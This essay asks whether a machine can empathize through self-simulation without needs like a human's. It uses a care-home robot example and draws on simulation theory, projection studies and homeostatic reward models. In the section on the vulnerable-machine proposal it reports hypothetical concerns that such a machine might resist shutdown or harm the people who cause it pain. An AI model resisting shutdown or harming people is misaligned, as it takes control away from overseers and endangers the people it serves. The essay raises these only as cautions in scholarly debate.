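# Does Empathy by Self-Simulation Require Needs Like the Target's?

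## Empathy, simulation and the proposal for vulnerable machines

Empathy is the capacity to understand or share what another creature is going through. One family of theories in psychology and philosophy explains it as self-simulation. On these theories, a person works out that a friend is frightened by using the same mental processes that would make them frightened in the friend's place, then attributing the result to the friend. If empathy works this way, it should matter how much the two parties have in common, which is rather little for a person and a machine.

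Suppose a care-home robot monitors its own battery and, when the charge drops to 15 percent, slows down and heads for its dock. One afternoon it is in a room with a woman who has eaten nothing since the previous evening. She is short-tempered, her hands shake a little, and she keeps glancing at the door, waiting for lunch. Like her, the robot has a supply of energy that runs down and can be replenished. But it has no stomach, and a low charge does not make it keep thinking about charging. Can it use its own response to low charge as a model of her hunger? If it cannot, could it still care whether she eats?

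### What the word covers

"Empathy" names several abilities that can occur separately. In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, Schaich Borg and Read start from the premise that different uses of empathic AI require different sets of these abilities. Here, the empathizer is the one who empathizes, and the target is the one whose state is at issue.

Cognitive empathy is knowing what state the target is in, whether or not the knowledge moves the empathizer. A fraudster who phones widows and can tell within a minute which ones are lonely has a lot of cognitive empathy, but he neither becomes lonely himself nor wishes them well.

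Affective empathy is entering a state like the target's because the target is in that state. A newborn who starts to cry because a nearby baby is crying has caught the other's distress, probably without any idea that there is another baby or any wish to help. Adults catch feelings from each other too. One nervous airline passenger can unsettle a whole row, and the neighbors usually put on headphones rather than comfort the passenger.

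Care, which psychologists also call empathic concern, is a motive to improve the target's welfare for the target's sake. A father with a screaming infant may know that something is wrong but not which state the child is in, and he may be too tired to share the distress. He still tries the bottle, then the diaper, then another blanket, because he wants the child to be all right.

Some definitions link these abilities. *Tool or Companion?*, an article on the psychological risks of chatbots, describes empathic concern as a motivation to help that results from sharing or understanding the other's emotions. On that definition, nobody could have empathic concern without sharing or understanding those emotions, so part of what the argument below has to prove would be true by definition. If care is instead defined by its aim, the target's welfare, the question of what causes it stays open.

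### Needs, in bodies and in machines

Homeostasis is the regulation of a body's internal conditions, such as blood sugar, temperature and water content, within ranges compatible with life. A homeostatic need is the requirement to keep one of these variables within its range. The set point is the value toward which the system regulates the variable, and the drive is a number measuring how far the variable is from that set point.

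Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, apply these terms to an artificial agent whose reward is proportional to the fall in its drive from one moment to the next. Food is very rewarding to such an agent when its energy is far below the set point, but gives no reward if the gap stays the same. They also require the agent to have a vulnerable body, meaning that its condition affects its ability to maintain that condition. For example, a starving animal grows too weak to forage, and a robot that slows down as its battery drains may not make it back to the dock.

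So the care-home robot has a need in this sense, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) compare a low battery to hunger and overheated motors to being too hot or too cold. They note that people do not readily attribute feelings to a vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger, and ask what separates a robot with a low battery from one that feels bad about it. Part of their answer is an artificial counterpart of the insula, a brain region that some neuroscientists think turns signals from the body into feelings. Low charge and being stuck under a sofa would both pass through one central hub, which would register them as bad before producing a warning light and slower, energy-saving movement. But Lim and Yalçin doubt that a pre-programmed table of bad states and matching behaviors amounts to feeling. They think a robot would come closer if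 it learned these connections through experience with people, as infants do.

Hunger is easy to describe in terms of set points, and bodily pain can be described that way tolerably well if tissue damage counts as a departure from the viable range. Grief is much harder to describe in these terms, because it is not obvious which variable a death pushes away from its set point or what would bring that variable back.

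### The proposal

The idea that machines should have needs of this sort, and that empathy might follow, comes largely from Man and Damasio, two neuroscientists at the University of Southern California. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they object that researchers who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals don't consider whose goals they are. A living thing has its own goal of staying alive, and in creatures with minds, feelings are the mental expression of how well they are meeting it. Man and Damasio want to give a machine a comparable goal by building it with a body that can be harmed and that it must maintain.

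In practice this means making the machine more fragile. In passages that Nerdist quotes from the article, Man and Damasio start by "introducing vulnerability" rather than by adding armor or processing power. One material they discuss is a rubbery electronic skin filled with droplets of liquid metal. When the skin tears, the droplets rupture and change the electrical conductivity of the damaged patch, which signals the injury to the machine.

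A robot driven to survive is an alarming thing to build, and Man and Damasio respond with two rules for robots: feel good, and feel empathy. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, in Science News, brought these rules to a wider public. Man and Damasio suggest that a robot with feelings would be safe, provided it could also know about the feelings of others. Homeostasis supplies the first rule, because a machine that regulates its own condition has a stake in feeling good. But protecting its own battery doesn't give a machine empathy, so the designer has to get that from somewhere else.

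Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and seven co-authors argued in *Science Robotics* in 2023 that work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behavior because it has concentrated on recognizing feelings and performing suitable responses while neglecting affect. They held that preventing this requires AI that is artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* compares such AI to human sociopaths, who also learn to read other people's emotions and respond to them in a purely cerebral way, a skill that does little to stop them from doing harm. AI is worse in one respect, because it lacks a sociopath's fear of what might happen to himself.

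The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence* accepts that machines can recognize emotions and mimic empathy without feeling what the other person feels, but limits the comparison by adding that a psychopath chooses his own purposes while a machine gets its purposes from its designers. Sociopaths also pose a difficulty for the proposal to make machines vulnerable. They get hungry, feel pain and will die, like the people they hurt, yet they feel little or no concern for them. So having needs like the target's is not enough for care, but it could still be necessary, which is the claim at issue here.

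Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the proposal in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, with Damasio again among the co-authors. They argue that vulnerability can lead to care. In their account, an embodied agent's sensors, motors and decision-making are parts of the world, and can wear out or break. Some states the agent can fall into allow no recovery, death being the extreme case. To avoid those states for a long time, the agent should keep many futures within reach. They call this empowerment, which is roughly how much influence the agent's actions have over what happens next. Other agents can widen or narrow the range of futures, so keeping them in working order often helps the agent. And because the agent controls even its own body imperfectly, it has no sharp boundary between itself and its surroundings. A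 partner who coordinates with it reliably may come to count as part of the self that it protects.

Most of this gives the agent a reason to look after others for its own benefit. Only the widening of the self comes close to care for the target's sake, and Christov-Moore and colleagues say only that it can happen. They also cite Yoshida and Man's simulations, in which agents that merely observed a partner's need did not share food, and sharing began only when the partner's drive counted as part of the agent's own. Eldercare is the first use that Christov-Moore and colleagues mention for such machines, but an agent that extends itself to reliable partners who enlarge its options has more reason to include an able-bodied technician than the hungry woman in the care home, who can do very little for it.

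### How much likeness the proposal claims

The proposal does not require a machine to feel hunger to care about hungry people. Man and Damasio write of a process "resembling" homeostasis and of "equivalents" to feeling. In another passage that Nerdist quotes, they allow that their robots might never have "full-blown inner experience in the human sense" but would still behave better. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must plan and act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". This requirement concerns how the machine uses the information that someone is suffering, and leaves open whether the machine's own harm must be of the same kind.

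Christov-Moore and colleagues say machines and people should share the predicament of being able to break down and to reach a point of no return. They expect this to make machines and people intelligible to each other, and they warn that systems which grow powerful before facing such constraints may end up with fundamentally alien motives. Yet the needs they suggest simulating are an energy store, worn joints, failing sensors and a limited computing budget, and they are willing to test the idea in environments quite unlike ours. They leave to future work how agents with different bodily constraints would deal with one another, which is the question raised by the robot and the hungry woman.

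A second open question is whether anyone should build such a machine. Lim and Yalçin worry that a robot capable of authentic empathy would have to be capable of pain, and that it might try to remove the sources of its pain, including the people who came to it for sympathy. *Artificial consciousness* mentions a call for a moratorium on such research until 2050, because a conscious machine might suffer. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that a machine with a drive to persist might resist shutdown. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, but this is conjecture, since neither design has been tried.

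### The argument

Together, the emphasis on shared vulnerability and a strict reading of self-simulation produce an argument that the robot can never care about the woman. Its four premises are listed below, each with the kind of finding that would refute it.

1. Empathy represents another's state by self-simulation. An empathizer who reliably gets the target's state right without running its own machinery for such states would refute this.
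2. A machine's needs differ in kind from hunger, pain and grief. This fails if low charge and low blood sugar turn out to be alike in whatever respects self-simulation makes use of.
3. Self-simulation cannot produce states outside the kinds that one's own needs give rise to. One accurate simulation of a state of some wholly unfamiliar kind would be a counterexample.
4. Caring about someone requires representing their states in this way. An agent that acts for the target's sake, while representing the target's state by some other means, would show that it does not.

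Therefore such a machine cannot care about humans.

No one cited above defends all of this, though most of its parts have some support. On the difference between human and machine needs, Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, points out that affect in organisms is part of an evolved biological system that works through hormones, neurotransmitters and particular brain structures, so adding it to a robot is not straightforward. Damasio himself told Cooperman, in *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, that artificial minds have "nothing to lose", and that any sense of itself a machine developed would not be "a consciousness like ours". Both points concern what feelings are made of or what they are like, and it takes a further step to conclude that the needs behind them differ in kind. The claim that self-simulation is limited draws on an everyday challenge that Lim and Yalçin put into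 words: how could you understand how I feel if you've never felt it yourself? *Artificial consciousness* describes a line of research on which a robot can behave ethically towards people only if it can empathize with them. This is close to the premise about care, though it concerns conduct and not motives.

The argument is valid on a charitable reading. If the robot's needs differ in kind from hunger, and self-simulation is limited to the kinds of need one has, then the robot cannot simulate hunger. If caring about the woman requires simulating her hunger, then the robot cannot care about her. This conclusion does not depend on the claim that all empathy is self-simulation. But that claim supports the premise about care, because if care requires empathy, and empathy is always self-simulation, then care requires self-simulation. Anyone who finds another way of representing people's states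 removes the best reason for holding the premise about care, though without refuting it outright.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. The premises concern hunger, pain and grief. People also need to stay mobile and keep their options open, and a vulnerable machine might share those needs. The argument therefore shows at most that the robot cannot care about the woman's hunger, her aching hip or the husband she misses, though it might still care whether she can get out of her chair.

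## How self-simulation works and what likeness it assumes

The argument's first premise is that empathy works by self-simulation. Psychologists and philosophers have described several processes of this kind, and some require much more of the empathizer than others. To compare them, suppose an aide at the care home has just finished lunch when she notices the hungry woman's short temper, shaking hands and glances at the door. What must the aide already have, in her body or her past, to understand the woman's state? And how would an empathizer that had never been hungry manage?

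### Changing places

In *The theory of moral sentiments*, Adam Smith (1759) used the word "sympathy" for roughly what people now call empathy. He starts with a man whose brother is on the rack. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013), a review of how people judge one another's emotional reactions, opens by quoting this passage. The man can't sense what his brother is suffering, so he can only imagine what he himself would feel in his brother's place. In the same way, the aide would imagine how she would feel if she hadn't eaten since last night, and would assume the woman felt that way.

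Imagining oneself in another's place seems to require a great deal of likeness, since someone who would feel nothing on the rack would learn nothing by imagining being there. But Smith also thought that a man could sympathize with a woman in childbirth, although he could not imagine suffering her pains as himself. Smith explained that sympathizers imagine being the other person, as well as being in that person's circumstances. When he consoles a friend whose only son has died, he asks what he would feel if he really were the friend, rather than what he would feel if he kept his own character and profession and lost a son.

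Imagining oneself in someone's situation and imagining being that person can give different results. When the aide imagines herself in the woman's situation, she keeps her own body, habits and history and changes only the surroundings. If she never eats before two in the afternoon, she may imagine herself in the woman's chair and feel comfortable. She will do better if she imagines being an eighty-year-old who has had breakfast at seven every day of her life and missed it this morning. The difference is greater for the robot. If it imagines itself in the chair with a full battery and no food since last night, it needs nothing. To imagine being the woman, it would have to imagine a need for food, and it has no such need of its own to draw on.

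Smith doesn't explain how the man imagines the pain of childbirth. Perhaps he draws on some other pain. Van Boven and colleagues ran a study similar to Smith's example with 139 undergraduates. Some read about Tom, a business executive who had been treated for testicular cancer, and others read about Sheila, whose son nearly died during a long and difficult birth. The students then rated how far they had mentally traded places with the person, from −3 (not at all) to +3 (it was their main strategy). Men averaged +1.73 for Tom and +0.98 for Sheila, while women averaged +2.17 for Sheila and +1.27 for Tom. Both groups gave lower ratings for the person of the other sex, but these were still well above the midpoint of the scale. About half the students could name an experience of their own that they considered similar, such as a serious flu, a boyfriend's cheating or a professor's unfair grading.

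So people will try to simulate experiences they cannot have by drawing on ones they have had, but they may not succeed. The ratings measure what the students thought they were doing, not whether remembering the flu helped anyone understand Tom.

Smith found hunger harder to sympathize with than childbirth. He writes that someone reading about a siege can easily imagine the grief and fear of the people inside, and feels a little of both. But reading about their hunger doesn't make anyone hungry, so we "cannot properly, even in this case, be said to sympathise with their hunger". If he is right, the well-fed aide cannot sympathize with the woman's hunger any more than the robot can. The aide can share the woman's worry that the kitchen has forgotten her, but that is a different state from hunger.

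Imagination may do slightly more than Smith allowed. In the experiments in *Mental Simulation of Visceral States Affects Preferences and Behavior* (2018), imagining a bodily state such as cold or hunger changed which activities appealed to people and how large a portion of food they chose. Like real hunger or cold, the imagined state changed what they wanted at that moment but not their general preferences. Imagined hunger therefore has some of the effects of real hunger, at least in people who have often been hungry before.

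### Running one's own mind offline

In the 1980s the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed the idea of changing places into a general account of how people predict and explain one another, known as simulation theory. Suppose the aide wants to know what the woman will do if lunch is late. She pretends to have the woman's beliefs, that lunch was due at half past twelve and it is now one o'clock, and her strong desire to eat. She feeds these pretend beliefs and desires into the process she uses to make her own decisions. The process runs offline, meaning that the aide does not act on its output, a decision to go and ask in the kitchen. Instead, she attributes the decision to the woman and expects her to get up.

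The same procedure can produce emotions. If the aide pretends to believe that the staff have forgotten her, she may feel slightly annoyed and can then attribute annoyance to the woman.

For this to work, the aide has to keep her own states out of the simulation, which Goldman calls quarantine. Suppose the aide knows that the cook is running late and lunch will arrive in ten minutes, but the woman doesn't. If the aide includes this knowledge in the simulation, she will expect the woman to wait patiently. Including the aide's own fullness can also make the woman's impatience seem unreasonable.

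The three philosophers disagree about how much the aide has to know about herself. Goldman thinks she recognizes which state the simulation has produced in her and then infers that the woman is in the same one. Gordon thinks she shifts her point of view, as an actor does in a role, until "I" stands for the woman, and then makes up her mind from that point of view without inferring the woman's state from her own. Heal makes the more limited claim that we follow other people's thinking by thinking about the same subject matter ourselves, which works because one thought gives a reason for the next. She doesn't extend this to influences that bypass reasons, such as the effect of alcohol on someone's judgment.

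Hunger also arises largely independently of reasons. It depends on hormones, blood sugar and the state of the stomach, and pretending to have missed breakfast will not lower the aide's blood sugar. So she cannot count on the simulation to produce hunger as it produced annoyance. She has to add it at the start, as a pretend desire to eat.

But a pretend desire doesn't require much likeness. A spectator at a chess match who hopes a player will lose can still work out that player's best move by pretending to want the player to win. If the robot has a general ability to plan, it can likewise take "I badly want food, and the food is behind that door" as a pretend input and correctly expect the woman to go to the door, even if it has never been hungry. It would have more trouble foreseeing that she will snap at someone who asks about the television, because snapping isn't part of a plan to get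 lunch. Her temper is a side effect of hunger in a body like hers, and a simulation will reproduce it only if the simulator's own machinery has a similar side effect.

The robot could also use its own low charge as the input. It would then predict that the woman will slow down and head for the dining room, much as it heads for its dock. That is a fair guess about where she wants to go, but it leaves out her temper, her shaking hands and her preoccupation with lunch.

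### Catching a state by perceiving it

So far the aide has been working something out deliberately. In 2002 the psychologist Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal proposed the perception-action model, in which much of empathy happens before anyone tries to empathize. By their definition, "attended perception of the object's state automatically activates the subject's representations of the state". The object is the target and the subject is the empathizer. A representation is a pattern of activity in the nervous system that reliably occurs in response to a given thing and that experience can modify. Once active, it triggers the bodily responses that belong to the state, unless something inhibits them. An aide who sees a resident wince may therefore tense slightly without having decided to imagine anything.

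Preston and de Waal use the model to explain three findings that recur across species, one of which is that animals respond more strongly to others who resemble them. According to the model, a movement activates the observer's own patterns in proportion to how well it fits them, so a monkey stretching out an arm affects a human observer more than a rat doing the same does. Monkeys that researchers had trained to react to another monkey's distress did not react when a white rat received electric shocks.

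Familiarity with the target also matters. A woman who has been married for forty years remembers many times when her husband was hungry, and may recognize his hunger from the way he shuts a cupboard.

Past experience has a similar effect. In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling either of two chains, but the chain with the larger reward also shocked another monkey in view. Most came to prefer the other chain, although it gave half as much food. One monkey stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for twelve. Monkeys that had received shocks themselves were more likely to go hungry in this way. Preston and de Waal suggest that these monkeys may have had a fuller representation of what the other monkey was going through.

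If empathizers always use their own representations, then "there is no empathy that is not projection", as Preston and de Waal put it. Projection is attributing one's own state to the target, whether or not the target shares it. On this view, the accuracy of projection depends on how closely the empathizer's representations resemble the target's and how much information about the target they contain.

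An empathizer that had never been hungry would lack the pattern that the woman's shaking hands should activate. The sight might activate nothing, or a pattern for cold or fear. But in the model, likeness is a matter of degree, and familiarity can make up for some of what is missing. Preston and de Waal retell the story of Kuni, a bonobo at an English zoo who caught a starling. When the bird would not move, Kuni climbed to the top of the tallest tree, unfolded its wings, and threw it into the air. Kuni can hardly have drawn on her own experience of flying, but this is the sort of help one would expect from an animal that knew something about birds. A single anecdote doesn't establish what she had in mind, however.

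Preston and de Waal also accept that people can be accurate or helpful by purely cognitive means, without matching the target's state. They think an empathizer who is sufficiently unlike the target needs a different strategy, which is to learn which response goes with which cue. The woman is very unlike the robot, so even on the perception-action model the robot might have to understand her without self-simulation.

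### Learning which signs go with a feeling

Heyes (2018), in *Empathy is not in our genes*, argues that we learn the links between seeing a state and having it, whereas she takes Preston and de Waal to be saying that we inherit them. Her hypothesis, learned matching, is that a link forms when someone has a feeling and perceives its outward signs at the same time. For example, a hungry baby cries and hears the crying. After enough repetitions, the sound alone causes some distress, even when it comes from another baby.

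Faces are harder to learn from, because babies can't see their own. Adults solve this problem by copying babies' expressions. In the studies Heyes reviews, Western infants spend about 65 percent of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver. The two make matching expressions about once a minute, and in 79 percent of those matches the caregiver is imitating the baby. People also learn from reacting to the same event together. A soccer fan sees disappointed faces around him when he is disappointed himself. Heyes gives the same explanation for how dogs catch their owners' feelings, because dog and owner have been startled by the same loud noises and pleased by the same visitors.

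Newborn babies cry when they hear other newborns cry, which looks like evidence for an inherited response. But they respond less to the cries of older babies, which sound less like their own. According to some evidence, they respond more to recordings of their own crying than to another baby's, and this would be an odd design for an instinct about other people. (One study found the reverse. Heyes suggests that the babies in it had heard their own cries only half a minute earlier, so that the other baby's were more of a novelty.)

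Training can reverse the empathic response in adults. In 1982, Englis and colleagues paired the sight of a person in distress with something pleasant for the observer. After 16 trials, the observers' faces and bodily reactions showed indifference to the other person's feelings, or something closer to envy and sadism.

Heyes also cites experiments in which rats froze and squeaked at another rat's electric shocks only if they had received shocks themselves. This would almost directly test whether an animal can empathize with a state it has never had. But in one of the experiments, which Russell Church published in 1959, rats with no experience of shock also pressed their lever less while a neighbor was being shocked, although they soon got used to it. The effect was larger in rats that had been shocked before, and largest in those that had been shocked at the same time as another rat. The effect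 of timing favors learned matching, because those rats had felt pain while perceiving another animal's pain. The reaction of the inexperienced rats suggests that a weaker response can occur without such learning.

On Heyes's hypothesis, an empathizer that is never hungry cannot form the link for hunger. But it might easily form a substitute, because two things can become associated by occurring together even if they are not alike. Suppose the care home's timetable lets the robot's charge run low late every morning, when the residents are waiting for lunch. The robot would register low charge while it watched people with shaking hands glance at the door. Eventually the sight of shaking hands alone might put it into its low-charge state. Heyes points to robots that have acquired matching responses in a similar way, from a person who imitated their facial expressions.

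It is doubtful whether the care-home robot would then be empathizing with the woman's hunger. Heyes counts a link as matching only if the sign and the response belong to the same emotional category, and the timetable doesn't guarantee that low charge and hunger belong to the same one. If the heating came on at noon and overheated the robot's motors, the robot would learn to associate the woman's shaking hands with being too hot.

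### Projecting thirst, cold and hunger

Psychologists have tested whether people's bodily states affect their judgments of others. Van Boven and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Van Boven and Loewenstein in 2003, in which people at a campus gym filled in a short survey either just before or just after vigorous exercise. They read about three hikers lost in the woods without food or water. Of those surveyed before exercise, 57 percent thought that thirst would be more unpleasant for the hikers than hunger. Of those surveyed afterward, who were thirsty themselves, 88 percent thought so. The share who predicted that thirst would be more unpleasant for themselves in the hikers' place was also higher after exercise, at 92 percent compared with 61 percent.

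A statistical analysis suggested that thirst changed people's judgments of the hikers only by changing their predictions about themselves, as one would expect if they were imagining themselves in the hikers' place. In a related study, 79 percent of participants described doing this when they imagined what a group of lost hikers had thought and felt. But the people at the gym answered the questions about themselves and about the hikers on the same survey, so some of the agreement between their answers may come from a wish to be consistent.

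Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth's experiments in *More Than Skin Deep* (2012) are evidence against a cruder explanation, that thirsty people have thirst on their minds and will see it everywhere. As they recount in The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial lawyers, they approached 120 students in Michigan in January, half in a library and half at a bus stop, where the temperature averaged 6°F. The students read about a hiker lost in winter with no food, water or extra clothes. Some read that he was a left-wing Democrat who supported gay rights, and others that he was a right-wing Republican who opposed them. In a second experiment, 141 students ate salty snacks, with or without water, before reading the same story. The table gives the percentage who picked cold (first experiment) or thirst (second experiment) as the hiker's worst discomfort.

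| Student's own state | Hiker shares the student's politics | Hiker has opposing politics |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, cold | 94% | 55% |
| Indoors, warm | 57% | 63% |
| Snacks without water, thirsty | 71% | 37% |
| Snacks with water, not thirsty | 20% | 26% |

The thirsty students had thirst on their minds whichever hiker they read about, but they projected it strongly only onto the hiker who shared their politics. O'Brien and Ellsworth also asked 62 students, before or after lunch, how much of a university's budget should go to food. For their own university, hungry students said 19 percent on average, and students who had eaten said 11 percent. For Ohio State, a rival, both hungry and fed students said about 11 percent. This result is weaker than the others because each of the four groups had only about 15 students.

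Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, likewise found that people projected thirst more when the target seemed similar to them. They also found that people projected their thirst only while it was unsatisfied.

Democrats and Republicans have the same need for warmth, and both hikers were lost in the same winter, so the students were equally similar to either hiker in the respect that mattered. Only the similarity they perceived differed, and this was enough to determine whether they projected their own cold. An empathizer can therefore share a need with the target without using it to understand them. An empathizer could also, it seems, make the opposite mistake by assuming the target is like itself and projecting a need the target doesn't have. A robot could make either mistake, depending on how it classified the woman. Giving it a need like hers would not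 ensure that it used that need to understand her.

The students who read about a political opponent still rated his coldness at about 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, whether they were indoors or outdoors. Students indoors gave a hiker who shared their politics about the same rating. So the students who read about an opponent could estimate his coldness without relying on how cold they were at the time. They may have used general knowledge about winter hikes, or they may have simulated being lost in the snow and kept their current state out of the simulation, as good quarantine requires. The experiments don't show which they did, and since the hiker is fictional, nobody can check which students judged him best.

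All the students had been cold and thirsty many times before. The experimenters varied how cold or thirsty the students were at the time, so the results show when a person's current state affects their judgments about someone else. They show much less about what someone who had never been cold could simulate.

### Knowing about hunger without simulating it

The aide may be inferring the woman's hunger from general knowledge rather than simulating it. She knows that the woman has not eaten since yesterday evening, that people who go that long without food get hungry, and that hungry people are often irritable and shaky. She can conclude from this that the woman is hungry, as a mechanic infers a flat battery from dim headlights. Philosophers call the view that we understand one another in this way the theory-theory, because it credits ordinary people with a theory of how minds work. An empathizer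 that had never been hungry could use such a theory as well as anyone, if it had some way to learn it.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols used people's mistakes in predicting behavior to argue for the theory-theory. If I predict your behavior by running machinery like yours, my simulation should share your quirks. When people consistently get a quirk wrong, they seem to be relying on a theory that leaves it out. Van Boven and colleagues review many such mistakes, which they call empathy gaps. People who have just eaten a large meal overestimate how well they will resist tempting food later. People who don't own an object underestimate how much they would value it if they did.

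Simulation theorists reply that these errors come from the inputs, not from the process of simulation. The well-fed person predicts badly because she has failed to include hunger in the simulation. Van Boven and colleagues' explanation is compatible with this reply. Strong emotions and bodily drives change what people pay attention to, how close events seem, how they interpret them and what they feel inclined to do. People have little insight into these changes, so they find it hard to imagine them in advance. But the reply also implies that sharing a need with the target doesn't guarantee an accurate simulation, since someone who gets hungry every day can still simulate hunger badly after lunch.

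The gym experiment is hard for a pure theory-theory to explain. My knowledge of lost hikers is the same before and after I exercise, so if I were only applying a theory, my thirst should make no difference. A defender could say that thirst changes which parts of the theory come to mind, but then thirst should have had the same effect for the political opponent.

Most participants in the debate, including Goldman on one side and Nichols and Stich on the other, have ended up combining the two views. Van Boven and colleagues propose that people first use self-simulation to predict how they would react in the target's situation, then draw on knowledge about other people to adjust the prediction for the ways in which they think the target differs from them. Heyes proposes a different mixture, in which an automatic system catches the target's feeling and a slower, controlled one interprets it in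 light of the context and the empathizer's relationship with the target. She thinks the controlled system could in principle produce a matching feeling without the automatic one, but suspects that this is rare in people because automatic matching responses are so common in adults.

If some such mixture is right, the first premise holds for only some of what people call empathy. The aide can empathize cognitively with the hungry woman by inference alone. The premise is more plausible for affective empathy, but even there an inference about the woman could start the process, as long as the empathizer can enter the right kind of state.

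A robot following Van Boven and colleagues' two steps would start from how it reacts at 15 percent charge and then correct for the differences between itself and the woman. The less its low charge resembles her hunger, the more its estimate of her reaction depends on those corrections. If the two states have nothing useful in common, the estimate depends entirely on the corrections, and the robot is applying a theory of hunger.

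## What it takes for two creatures' needs to be alike

Two needs can be alike in some respects but not others. At least five respects matter in assessing the argument's second premise, which is that a machine's needs differ in kind from hunger, pain and grief.

Two creatures may regulate the same variable. The woman and the aide both have to keep up their blood sugar. The robot doesn't, but like them it has to avoid overheating, though its limit is a very different temperature.

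Two creatures' needs may be alike in having the same control structure: a sensor that measures a variable, a set point to compare the reading with, and a way to correct the difference. This standard is easy to meet, because even a thermostat has that structure.

Two creatures' needs may be alike in how good and bad states steer their behavior. When the woman is hungry, food becomes more attractive, the television becomes less interesting, and she learns what time the kitchen opens. A robot that docks at 15 percent charge because of a fixed rule learns nothing from running low.

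Two creatures may be vulnerable to the same harms. An unmet need can weaken or kill a creature, quickly or slowly, with or without a chance of recovery.

Two creatures may also show their needs through the same outward signs. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave two simulated agents the same function for turning an internal energy level into an outward expression, assuming that animals of one species express themselves in similar ways. A robot and a woman don't share such a function.

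Different processes of self-simulation rely on different items from this list. Predicting the woman's next move offline requires a state that steers decisions as hunger does. Learned matching requires outward signs that the empathizer can perceive in itself.

### One number for two needs

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out a mathematical theory of how animals' needs give rise to rewards. They treat an animal's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, and its drive as the distance from that point to the set point. Their general formula has two adjustable exponents. For a single energy variable, Yoshida and Man use a simpler version, the squared distance:

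D = (s − s*)²

Here s is the current value and s* is the set point. The reward for a fall in drive is then:

r = β(D_now − D_next)

The positive constant β only sets the scale. Keramati and Gutkin proved that if an animal gives more weight to sooner rewards than to later ones, the behavior that earns it the most reward also best keeps it near its set points. Without that extra weight, an animal could stray far from a set point without losing any reward overall, because returning would earn back everything it lost by straying.

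We can compare the robot with the woman by expressing each reading as a fraction of its set point, so that a full battery and a blood sugar of 90 milligrams per deciliter both count as 1. If both readings are 0.8, each is 0.2 below its set point, and each drive is 0.2² = 0.04. If a few minutes on the dock raise the robot's reading to 0.9 and a glass of juice does the same for the woman's, both drives fall to 0.01 and, with β set to 1, both rewards are 0.03. If both had started at 0.6, the same rise of 0.1 would have given each a reward of 0.07. This is consistent with the fact that food is more rewarding to someone who is hungrier.

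The equality depends heavily on the choice of scale. At 0.8 the woman's blood sugar is 72, near the bottom of the normal range, while a robot with 80 percent of its charge has nothing wrong with it. At 0.6 her blood sugar is 54, which doctors treat as serious, and the robot could still work for hours. When the robot heads for its dock at 15 percent, its drive is about 0.72. A person with the same drive would have a blood sugar below 14 and would probably be in a coma. A designer could rescale the battery to make the numbers fit better, but the match would then come from the designer's choice of scale.

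Squaring also discards the direction of the gap, so being 0.2 above the set point gives the same drive as being 0.2 below it. If a designer squares the gaps for food and water and adds them, thirst makes no difference to how rewarding food is. In animals, a strong need of one kind reduces the reward from meeting another, and Keramati and Gutkin choose their exponents partly to reproduce this effect.

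Hunger also doesn't simply track blood sugar. The liver releases stored sugar between meals, so the woman may be very hungry while her blood sugar is almost normal. The robot has no comparable reserve. Some set points also move. Gerrans (2020), in *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience*, contrasts blood oxygen, which the body holds within tight limits, with blood pressure, which has to rise and fall with circumstances. Finally, the number 0.04 doesn't represent the shaking hands, the short temper or whatever it is like to be hungry.

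A machine could have some of what this simple example omits, such as the ability to act before a need arises. Animals do this when they eat before they run low. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave animals a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after a cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do the same, using only rewards for reducing drive.

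The table applies the five tests to the needs in the argument.

| Likeness | Hunger and low power | Bodily pain and damage signals | Grief and any machine need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated variable | Similar: both are stores of energy | Similar: intact tissue, intact hardware | None that is easy to name |
| Control structure | Much the same | Much the same, if the machine can protect or repair itself | Poor match: nothing restores what is gone |
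| Steering of behavior | Possible, if the machine learns from running low | Possible, if damage matters to the machine | Only after an attachment to one individual |
| Ways of being harmed | Different: a machine can restart | Partly alike: parts wear out, but most are replaceable | Different, unless a loss disrupts much of what the machine does |
| Outward signs | Few in common, apart from slowing down | None, unless a designer adds them | None, unless a designer adds them |

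### Hunger, low power and scarce computing

Hunger and low power are the closest pair. In both cases a store runs down with use, and refilling it ends the need. A robot whose rewards came from reducing its drive could learn from low charge much as the woman learns from hunger. It might learn to prefer routes that pass the dock, and to stop other tasks sooner when its charge was lower.

The two differ in what happens if nobody meets the need. A person who goes without food for long enough dies, and food cannot revive her. If the robot's battery runs flat in the corridor, an aide can push it to the dock, and an hour later it will work as before.

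But this difference comes from the robot's design. A computer's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. If the robot kept everything it had learned about the residents in working memory, with no saved copy, a flat battery would permanently erase it. A simulation's rules can create a similar danger. In one of Yoshida and Man's simulated worlds, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it, and the run ends if either agent falls below −1. But the end of a run isn't much like death, because the program starts another run and the agents keep what they have learned.

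The need for computing power is less like hunger than the need for electric charge is. Food and charge can be stored, but a robot can't save unused processor time for later. In that respect computing power is more like air. But a person without air dies within minutes, whereas a program without processor time stops and can later resume from the same instruction. A robot with too little computing power responds slowly or plans fewer steps ahead, rather like a tired person. However, a person's tiredness builds up until she sleeps, while a program isn't impaired by waiting all day for the processor.

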